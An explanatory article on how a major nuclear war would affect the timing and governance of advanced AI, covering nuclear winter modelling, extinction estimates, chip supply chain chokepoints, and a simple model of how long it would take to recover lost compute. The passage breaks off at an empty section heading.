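# How a nuclear war would affect the timing and governance of advanced AI

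## What a major nuclear war is, and how it could affect AI

A major nuclear war is one in which nuclear-armed great powers use many warheads against each other. A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals, such as the United States, Russia or China. No such war has ever happened, and research has mostly concerned the direct harms, meaning death and destruction from blast, fire, fallout, cooling and famine. But in most of the nuclear wars that scientists have modelled, more than half of humanity is still alive two years later, and about a billion people survive even in the worst case. Some survivors would know how to build artificial intelligence (AI), and others could relearn it. The war could affect when they build it, who builds it first and what rules they work under.

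These questions are about the war's indirect effects, meaning how it changes later events. They mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. "Advanced AI" is a looser term for systems at, near or beyond that level. Such systems need a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run them, and compute depends on chips, buildings and electricity supplies that a war can destroy. Some writers also fear lock-in, in which a set of values, rulers or institutions becomes practically permanent. They think advanced AI could let its owners bring that about, so they care a good deal about who could build it after a war.

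Few people have written directly about how a nuclear war would affect AI. Counts of nuclear weapons are fairly reliable, and scientists can test parts of the climate models against real fires and volcanic eruptions. Claims about the effects on AI are based mostly on arguments from history, and sometimes on one author's guess.

### The weapons, and three cases of war

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, held by nine states. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. Russia had about 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 290, Britain 225 and India 190, according to the SIPRI figures in LB.ua's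 *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026). China is adding warheads faster than any other state, and no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since New START lapsed in February 2026, according to News.at's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu* (2026).

A nuclear war's effect on AI depends less on the number of warheads fired than on what survives. In *limited nuclear use*, the combatants fire a few weapons, and governments and industry stay mostly intact. In a *large exchange*, they fire hundreds or thousands, but the climate does not cool severely. In a *nuclear-winter war*, they also fire hundreds or thousands, and the smoke cools the climate enough to cause worldwide famine. "Major nuclear war" means either a large exchange or a nuclear-winter war.

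The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report requested by the US Congress, proposes four scenarios for future modelling: a single detonation, a war of 150 warheads between regional powers, a moderate strategic exchange of 400, and an exchange of 2,000 between major powers. The single detonation is limited nuclear use, and the two largest exchanges are major nuclear wars if great powers fight them. The regional war is harder to classify. If India and Pakistan fought it, it would devastate South Asia but leave American and Chinese AI laboratories untouched, unless smoke from the burning cities ruined harvests everywhere else.

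The committee also thought that much earlier work had assumed wars that were too big. Many studies assumed that tens of thousands of high-yield warheads would explode, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and some assumed that each side would fire its entire arsenal. The committee thought each side was more likely to fire about half.

### Deaths, cold and hunger

The best-known estimates come from a group of climate and crop modellers centred on Rutgers University. They assume that a given number of weapons explode over cities, then estimate how much soot the fires would send into the stratosphere, in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. They use a climate model to estimate how the soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight, and crop and fishery models to estimate how many calories would be lost as a result. They then compare the remaining calories with what each country's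 people need to stay alive. Weapon yields are given in kilotons (kt); the Hiroshima bomb's was about 15 kt.

| War | Warheads on cities | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kt | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, middle case | 250 of 50 kt | 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kt | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
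| United States and allies, Russia, China | 4,400 of 100 kt | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, gives the rounded figures that people usually repeat: over 2 billion dead from a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. In every row of the table, hunger kills several times as many people as the bombs do. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) models the cooling behind the last row, using 150 Tg of soot. Average global surface temperature fell by more than 8 °C in both of the climate models it used. Calorie production from the main crops then drops by around 90 per cent three to four years after the war, compared with 7 per cent in the 5 Tg case. Even a 7 per cent drop would exceed any fall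 in world harvests since records began in 1961.

The starvation counts depend on harsh assumptions: international food trade stops completely, people eat only half of the grain that now feeds livestock while animals eat the rest, and nobody develops new foods. The figure of about a billion survivors is based on the 2010 population of the countries the model covers, which was 6.7 billion. If people ate all the crops now grown as feed, wasted nothing and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. That degree of sharing is unrealistic after a nuclear war, but much of the death toll depends on politics and logistics.

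The cold would be most severe in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the great powers lie. Australia and New Zealand would fare best, though they would probably receive many refugees. A war that caused a nuclear winter would therefore change which countries could take on ambitious projects afterwards, even among those that no warhead hit.

The bottom row is probably closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate. In that scenario, 4,400 warheads hit urban targets, more than all states combined had deployed in January 2026. The National Academies committee's largest scenario uses fewer than half as many warheads, and the committee asked modellers for a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets.

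The most contested step is how much soot would rise into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot is most likely to reach the stratosphere in a firestorm, a fire so intense that it pulls in air from all sides and feeds itself. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' studies of a nuclear war in South Asia. Mills and colleagues found that it would cause a global nuclear winter, while Reisner and colleagues found much smaller effects. The groups made different assumptions about the soot and the kind of fire.

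Alan Robock of Rutgers and his co-authors then argued that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that forming clouds release, and covered too short a period. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos scientists reran the fire with a range of fuel loads and defended the wind speed and the length of the run. They agreed that no firestorm had formed, and argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. They also agreed that the heat from clouds needed more research.

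That last concession looks important because water vapour gives off heat as it condenses, which drives a plume higher. Later simulations that included moisture lofted far more smoke than dry ones. The Los Alamos runs also used 15-kiloton bombs. A 100-kiloton warhead can start fires over roughly 60 square kilometres, compared with 11 for the Hiroshima bomb, so a firestorm would be more likely to form. For both reasons, it seems wrong to scale the Los Alamos result for South Asia up to a war between great powers. Doing so gives about 0.2 °C of cooling and under 1 Tg of soot from 4,400 detonations, while the Rutgers group estimates 150 Tg. Analysts who try to weigh both sides have guessed that a full war between Russia and NATO would produce 20 to 50 Tg of soot, with perhaps 2 to 6 °C of cooling.

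Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He attributes this split largely to the laboratories' interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. He may be right about the motive, but the motive isn't evidence about how a modern city would burn. The National Academies committee took no side. It did no modelling of its own, excluded fallout, and found that some of the largest uncertainties were in fires and emissions and in how people would behave. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Until the dispute over cooling is settled, claims about AI that depend on a worldwide famine are less well supported than those that depend only on the destruction of cities.

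### Why extinction is unlikely

If a nuclear war killed everyone, no one would be left to develop AI. Most analysts who have looked at the evidence think extinction is improbable.

The most detailed argument comes from Luisa Rodriguez, who asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction within about a generation. In one of her cases, 90 per cent of people die, infrastructure is heavily damaged and there is a nuclear winter. That leaves 800 million people, not far from the Rutgers group's worst result, and she thinks extinction would then be very unlikely. In a much harsher case, where a worse winter and biological weapons kill 99.99 per cent of people and leave 800,000, she still considers extinction fairly unlikely.

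One of her reasons is that survivors would have food stocks and other leftover supplies for a while, and could use this "grace period" to learn farming and fishing. The other is that a few hundred to a thousand people may be enough to repopulate the Earth, and scattered groups would not all fail together. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance rises to 45 per cent, but this requires believing that a community the size of a small city would almost always die out completely.

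Rodriguez acknowledges that the assumption of independence between groups is a weak point, since cooling would affect many groups at once. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, before accounting for a ruined climate. She describes the work as a first step and spent only five to ten hours on one of its main sections.

Estimates of the risk that nuclear war would cause human extinction vary enormously. In the discussion under the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, one participant put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1 per cent. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the risk at about 6 in a trillion per year, some 600,000 times lower than the figure it takes from a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.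 Its estimate relies on a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if food runs short, derived from the typical lifespan of a mammal species. A critic replied that how long species usually last is little guide to whether a starving one will survive. Another objected that the estimate should average over the possibility that the model is wrong, since a 10 per cent chance that the true risk exceeds 0.001 per cent is enough to put the estimate above 0.0001 per cent. These objections seem right, and they make the figure of 6 in a trillion hard to take seriously, but they still leave the risk small.

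The risk of human extinction from nuclear war could grow if countries built much larger arsenals. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) agrees that extinction is unlikely with current arsenals, but considers what a new arms race could produce. The world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the Cold War peak. If the United States and China spent the share of their economies on defence that was normal in the 1950s, and put half of that into nuclear weapons, he estimates that each could produce more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. With several warheads on each missile, the total could reach millions in a decade or so. An all-out war would also be more likely to involve engineered pandemics, which the Soviet Union developed for use in such a war. The low estimates of extinction risk therefore apply to today's stockpiles, and if the world rearmed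 after a first nuclear war, a second might be much more likely to cause extinction.

### Where the idea came from

The argument that a war matters for its effect on AI goes back at least to Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tomasik argued that, extinction aside, catastrophes matter most through their effect on cooperation. He thought a cautious and cooperative world would build AGI with many people's values in mind, while a world at war would race to build whatever worked. Tomasik cares above all about reducing suffering, and he wrote partly for people who care about nothing else. In a note added in 2015, he said he had become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes is good by that standard, mainly because some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, might cause complete extinction, which would also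 prevent future suffering. This doubt about his ethical conclusion does not weaken the link he drew between war and cooperation.

Others with different aims came to similar views. They often speak of a "trajectory change", meaning a lasting change in how good the future is that falls short of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). Tomasik quotes Carl Shulman's opinion that such effects of nuclear war, including a loss of liberal values, "could have a comparable or greater role in long-run impacts" than extinction. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* quotes a passage by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote that a global catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress and weaken open societies against authoritarian ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord called great-power war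 a "risk factor", meaning something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself.

Commenters raised this point again in forum debates about extinction. Under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, one objected that a worse trajectory after a collapse might be the greatest existential threat from nuclear war, though he thought the trajectory could change for better or worse. Under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another considered a war with Russia that largely destroys the NATO economies and their semiconductor supply chains, leaving China to dominate the world as powerful AGI arrives. He argued that the chance of permanent totalitarianism would then be quite different, even without a nuclear winter. The poster agreed that this was relevant but said hardly anyone had studied how likely lock-in is, or how much it matters whether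 a democracy or a dictatorship builds AGI first. He was right about both gaps in the research, and they affect much of the subject.

### From the war to AI, link by link

The argument has several links, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

A major nuclear war would destroy or cut off some of what AI developers need: chip factories, data centres, power stations, skilled people and the trade that connects them. The speed of recovery would then determine whether the loss of compute delays them by a few years or several generations. More than one power would probably survive and rebuild. Fear could push these rivals to race for AGI, or they could be too exhausted to try. States that have just fought may find an agreement on AI impossible to trust, but they may also want one more than before, as governments did when they founded the United Nations after the Second World War.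 Political values could shift too, since people who have lived through such a war may accept rulers and methods that they would once have refused. Whoever eventually builds advanced AI will do so with the chips, rivals, treaties and political habits that the war has left. If lock-in is possible, those conditions could last a very long time.

Some of these links have opposite effects, so the total effect can't be judged from any one of them. For instance, a long delay might give people time to learn how to build AI safely, while the hostility that follows a war might make them careless once they resume building it.

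The National Academies committee warned that every step from detonation to social consequences adds uncertainty. The effects on AI begin roughly where the committee's chain of causes ends, so they are more uncertain still.

The war might even start because of AI. OscarD (2026), whose post quotes Beckstead, imagines a country that fears it is losing a race to superintelligence and starts a war. The war escalates, a severe nuclear winter follows, and fewer than a billion people survive. Unlike survivors of a war over territory, they would know that an AI race had already led to nuclear war, and they would approach rivalry and agreement with that in mind.

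Which links matter most depends on the kind of war. After limited nuclear use, most chip factories would still be running, and any effect on AI would come through rivalry, agreements and values. A large exchange would affect AI through every link at once, and might ruin some powers while leaving others nearly intact. If a war caused a nuclear winter with famine on the scale of the worst estimates, recovery would matter most, because it might be a long time before anyone had enough compute to race.

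## What the war would destroy of the AI supply chain

Developers train and run advanced AI on specialised chips. A nuclear war could destroy the chips already in data centres or leave them without power, and it could stop factories from making more. Most of the installed chips are in the United States, while most of the factories are in East Asia and rely on machines, software and materials from elsewhere. The world could therefore lose the ability to make new AI chips while keeping nearly all of its existing ones, or lose most of its existing chips while production continues.

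### Making a chip

The shares in the table come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which measured how much of each step in the AI supply chain a few firms or countries control. About a dozen companies share the market for AI models, but earlier steps have far fewer suppliers. Akimitsu argues that the danger at these steps is losing the input altogether, since even a steep price rise adds little to the cost of the finished product.

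| Input | Who supplies it | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% | New designs |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | New advanced factories, and eventually repairs at old ones |
| Fabrication of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan, 92% | Nearly all new AI processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, essentially 100% | Finished AI chips, even where processors are in stock |
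| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | Joining processors and memory into a working AI chip |

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that American companies do most of the chip design. Nvidia's chips alone provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Designs are computer files, so copies could survive even if a company's headquarters were destroyed. A factory that already had the patterned plates used to print a chip could keep making it for a while, but nobody would be designing its successor.

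Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes lithography machines that use it, with parts from Germany, the United States and elsewhere. Factories that already own the machines could run them without ASML until they needed spare parts or specialist repairs.

Fabrication is the step people worry about most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabrication plants, or fabs, needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. The figure of 92 per cent for Taiwan dates from 2019, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, has since begun production in Arizona. In July 2026 it raised the number of fabs it plans there to 12 (Chen, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, 2026). Taiwan's economy minister still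 thought the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). There is little spare capacity anywhere, since TSMC's most advanced lines were already running at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

The processor needs fast memory beside it. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, control nearly 80 per cent of that market, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), and the American firm Micron supplies the rest. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a packaging process that has no alternative "at comparable scale or yield", according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, to about 80,000 wafers a month, and aimed for 130,000 by the end of 2026. Packaging can therefore grow quickly when an experienced company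 expands in peacetime, but this is little evidence of how fast a newcomer could start from nothing.

China has a partly separate supply chain. It has large capacity for older kinds of chip, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make. But the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraints are memory and less advanced manufacturing processes. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, however, Huawei's output could be a large part of the remaining production.

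### Data centres, power, people and money

The United States had 67 per cent of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in 2024, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). Companies' published plans would raise the world total to 48.5 gigawatts and the American share to 73 per cent by 2030. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

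China's share is harder to estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put it at around 15 per cent of supercomputer performance in March 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. The lower figure leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up a third of China's total.

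Within each country, large sites hold much of the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Losing a data centre immediately stops AI training and use there, and replacing it requires new chips as well as a new building.

Data centres also need a great deal of electricity. Natural gas supplies about 40 per cent of the power for American data centres, according to The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026), so damage to gas supplies could shut down sites far from any explosion. Even before a war, waiting for power often delays construction, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found that this wait matters more to new projects than energy prices or taxes. In the United States, the wait to connect a new generator to the grid is about five years, and transmission lines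 can take four to eight years to build. An emergency government could waive permits and queues, but it would still need equipment such as transformers, many of which come from South Korea and Japan, as the consultancy The Asia Group points out. China refines nearly half of the world's copper.

The talent is less concentrated than the chips, though the United States and China still have most of it. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 and found that 42 per cent of its top group worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. That count is four years old and doesn't cover chipmaking. Fabs need different people, who know how to tune hundreds of process steps until enough of the chips work. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites reports that a few people at TSMC hold much of this knowledge. If they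 died or fled, an undamaged fab might produce very little.

Money would also run short. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of the country's output, and the world total was close to $1 trillion, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Epoch AI expected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of these companies would be spending more than their operations brought in. Spending on that scale depends on investors who expect growth and customers who can pay, and a war could remove both. Without new investment, existing data centres would keep working, but construction of new ones would stop.

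### What stops at once and what runs down

Explosions and fires would destroy buildings within hours, and a failing grid could shut down data centres in places no warhead hit. Many data centres have backup generators, usually with fuel for a day or a few days. After that the chips would stop working, but losing power wouldn't ruin them, and their owners could restart them when electricity returned.

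Chips that survived a war would wear out with use, but their owners could probably run them for years if they had electricity. Meta reported the failures that occurred during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. Faulty chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every interruption meant the permanent loss of a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year, and half would be left after roughly seven years without replacements. The true rate may be lower, because operators can return some faulty chips to service. But it may be higher after a war, when cooling is poor, power is erratic and nobody sells spare parts.

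Chip fabs continuously use up gases, chemicals and machine parts, many of which come from abroad. A fab that lost its suppliers might have to stop within weeks or months, even if it had power and a full staff.

### What lesser shocks show

After an earthquake off Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC said it had restored more than 70 per cent of its tools within ten hours, but recovery can take much longer. When Texas lost power in a winter storm in 2021, Samsung's fab there needed more than a month to return to normal, even though it had some warning and the building was sound. The 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped a major plant of the chipmaker Renesas for about three months. As many as 2,500 people a day helped Renesas recover, many of them sent by its customers. After a major nuclear war, those customers might be unable to help.

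The 2011 earthquake also affected firms far from the damage. Carvalho and colleagues, cited by Akimitsu, traced the losses from suppliers to customers and from customers to suppliers. In a separate study of natural disasters, Barrot and Sauvagnat found that customers lost most when the missing input was specific and hard to replace, as most of the inputs in the table are.

A severe chip shortage lasted from 2020 to 2022 even though nearly all of the world's fabs were standing. Demand for electronics jumped during the pandemic, and carmakers that had cancelled chip orders found no spare capacity when they tried to buy again. As a result, carmakers built millions fewer cars in 2021. A nuclear war would reduce demand as well as supply, so the comparison is loose, but the shortage shows how little spare capacity the industry keeps.

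The Iran war of 2026 is a better test of what happens when materials stop moving. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping from the end of February. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, as Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* noted, and supplies most of Taiwan's. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's told Fortune (2026) that chipmakers have no viable substitute at scale. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) tentatively concluded that a long closure would slow data-centre expansion but probably not derail it. The early evidence supports this. TSMC's sales rose 12.1 per cent from the first quarter to the second, with its most advanced lines full, according to figures in Focus Taiwan. But this war cut off only a few inputs, most trade continued, and companies could still look for other suppliers.

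Studies of a war over Taiwan rely on judgement because none has happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, list about a dozen ways an invasion could halt or divert TSMC's output, including sabotage of the fabs by any of several parties, staff refusing to work, and suppliers withholding materials or disabling software remotely. They also expect moving production elsewhere to take years, because other fabs have no free capacity and would have to adapt each design to a different process. They consider transformative AGI by 2043 much less likely than many other forecasters do, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on that forecast.

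Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, but *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a Taiwan war would disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwanese production. Both could be right, since Epoch AI modelled how a loss of chips would spread through the economy, while the second argument is about China's own fabs. The second argument also assumes that nobody bombs those fabs, which is a poor assumption for a major nuclear war in which China takes part.

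Repairs to damaged power grids have also relied on outside help. Puerto Rico took about 11 months to restore power to nearly all customers after Hurricane Maria in 2017, with crews and equipment from the mainland. Ukraine has kept much of its grid running through years of Russian strikes by repairing it repeatedly, partly with donated parts. A large nuclear exchange would damage many grids at once and might also hit the countries that make replacement parts, so similar help might not be available.

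### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics over a wide area without any blast on the ground. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose from air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, making them emit a burst of radio energy. The fastest part of this electromagnetic pulse (EMP) lasts well under a millionth of a second and can damage electronics, especially equipment attached to cables that collect the energy. A slower part lasts for seconds or minutes and drives currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does.

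Direct evidence of the damage a nuclear electromagnetic pulse can do comes mostly from tests in 1962. An American explosion over the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and Soviet tests over Kazakhstan damaged telephone and power lines. A similar pulse could do more damage today, because modern chips run at much lower voltages than 1962 electronics and modern grids rely on digital controls. But many buildings now have surge protection, and metal server cases block some of the energy.

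Experts disagree about how long power grids would be disrupted by the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. A US congressional commission warned in 2008 that an attack could black out much of the country for a very long time. A 2019 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, found that a single explosion could black out several states but would probably destroy few large transformers. Critics thought the study assumed too weak a pulse. The study also covers only one explosion over an otherwise intact country, while a major nuclear war could involve several pulses and leave few crews to make repairs.

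The effects of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse are often compared to the solar storm that shut down Quebec's grid in 1989. Power returned to most customers within about nine hours, but a solar storm resembles only the slow part of a pulse, and a nuclear war would also burn cities. There is little public evidence on how a modern AI data centre would respond to a pulse. The grid would probably be more vulnerable than the chips, and unplugged chips in storage would probably be safest. A pulse might therefore stop AI work across a continent while leaving much of the hardware usable.

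### What is hard to destroy

Published AI research exists in many thousands of copies, on servers, laptops and paper, in almost every country. Anyone who recovered a good collection would have the main methods behind today's systems, but not the unpublished techniques of the leading laboratories, and very little of the practical knowledge needed to run a chip factory.

Trained models are also easy to copy. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The weights of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. DeepSeek released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. This suggests that people run such models widely, though OpenRouter is only one platform.

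Companies keep their best proprietary models under tighter control and in fewer places than open models to prevent theft, so a war could destroy them while somewhat weaker open models survive. Small models would also be useful to survivors with little hardware. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, gets comparable results on several benchmarks.

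Much of the world's AI hardware is outside the countries most likely to fight. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists private computing clusters in Japan and South Korea, among other places. If a war destroyed every AI chip in the United States and China, about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute would remain, based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so survivors would have the equivalent of about 3 million, nearly 190 times as many as Meta used in its Llama 3 run. This estimate is rough because it combines two different counts. The chips would also be spread across many countries, some of which might be in the war themselves. Still, a war seems unlikely to leave the world without usable AI hardware, unless survivors had no electricity to run it.

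### Which input fails first

After limited nuclear use, funding would probably be the first part of the AI supply chain to fail. South Korea's stock market fell almost 20 per cent when the Iran war broke out, and investors might react more strongly to the first nuclear attack since 1945. Data centres and most fabs would keep running. The exception is a conflict around Taiwan or Korea, where shipping might stop and engineers might leave even if no weapon landed near a fab. The supply of new AI chips would then fail first, though the United States would still have most of the chips already installed.

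In a large exchange, electricity would be the first thing to fail in the countries under attack. Many surviving data centres there would shut down within days, once their backup fuel ran out. The supply of new chips would depend on who was fighting. A war between the United States and China would probably draw in Taiwan, so the world could lose most of its installed chips and most of its capacity to make more. A war between Russia and NATO might leave Taiwanese and South Korean fabs standing, but they would lose American design software, Dutch lithography support and many of their customers. They could keep making existing designs until parts ran short. If no one attacked China, it would keep its data centres and its smaller domestic chip industry.

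In a war that caused a nuclear winter, the combatants would lose electricity first, as in a large exchange, but elsewhere the first shortage would be food. Workers who are starving, or who must farm and fish, can't run a fab, and governments would need electricity for more urgent uses than training AI. Taiwan and South Korea would be especially vulnerable because they import so much of their fuel. Dimmer sunlight would also cut solar power, and less rain would reduce hydropower. Australia and New Zealand would have better prospects for food, but neither makes advanced chips. They might still have books, model weights and some working data centres, but no way to replace the chips as they failed.

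## How long AI development would be set back

The delay is how much later AGI would arrive after a nuclear war than without one. Forecasters disagree about when it would arrive without a war. Predictions published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because people are predicting different things.

### When AGI would arrive without a war

Some of the earliest dates for advanced AI come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, a capability close to AGI, before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

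The group's forecasts have moved quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates. The large change in November came mainly from one estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Even in the group's most aggressive August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. But METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it, so the new dates rely heavily on an imprecise estimate. Lifland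 and colleagues also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

The latest date comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters whose median answer in spring 2026 was 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares LEAP's forecast with the *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining the term. LEAP's strict definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

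Recent evidence supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it slightly. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast that looks decades ahead, but the results are a reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate.

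The baseline date for AGI affects how much a war could delay it, as well as the point from which the delay is measured. If AGI arrives in 2028, a war in 2035 can't delay it. If a war came in 2027 instead, developers might already have nearly all the compute they needed, and the delay would depend mainly on how much of it survived.

### Three parts of a delay

The delay would include the years in which AI makes no progress because survivors lack power, food or safety. Replacing the lost stock of compute would take more time, even if the industry grew as fast as before. If survivors had less money, fewer skilled people and worse factories, slower growth would add further delay.

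A simple formula covers the lost stock and the slower growth. Suppose a share *f* of the world's AI compute survives, and the stock then multiplies by *g* every year. After *t* years, survivors have *f* × *g*^*t* of what the world had before the war. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives:

years needed to regain the old level = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

If 1 per cent of compute survives and compute again grows fivefold a year, regaining the old level takes about 2.9 years. If compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, it takes about 17.5 years. Fivefold is near the top of the range for recent growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Growth of 1.3-fold is roughly what the industry might manage if chips kept improving but spending did not increase.

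| Share of compute that survives | Years to regain it at 5× a year | At 2× a year | At 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 18% (every chip in the US and China lost) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 10.0 | 26.3 |

If compute grows fivefold a year after the war, the delay is only about a year and a half longer when 1 per cent of compute survives than when 10 per cent does. When 1 per cent survives, slowing growth from fivefold to 1.3-fold a year adds nearly 15 years to the delay. Each year of pause adds another year. The length of the pause and the later growth rate therefore matter more than the share of compute destroyed.

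AGI might need more compute than the world had before the war. If it needs ten times as much, fivefold annual growth would get there in 1.4 years without a war. Survivors starting from 1 per cent of prewar compute and growing it 1.3-fold a year would need 26.3 years, so the delay would be about 25 years plus the pause. That probably overstates the delay, because spending on computing is already so high that fivefold growth couldn't last long even without a war.

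The formula also assumes that surviving chips last forever. If chips failed at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training run and were not replaced, ten years of continuous use would add nearly four years to the time needed to regain the old level at 1.3-fold growth. After several decades there might be no working chips left, and the delay would then depend on how soon somebody could make new ones.

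Better algorithms could shorten the delay by reducing the compute needed for a given result. Researchers with a few thousand chips and reliable electricity could keep working on algorithms before the chip factories were rebuilt. A government might also collect the surviving chips for a single wartime programme, which could then start a large training run long before the world's total compute returned to its pre-war level.

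### The one explicit estimate

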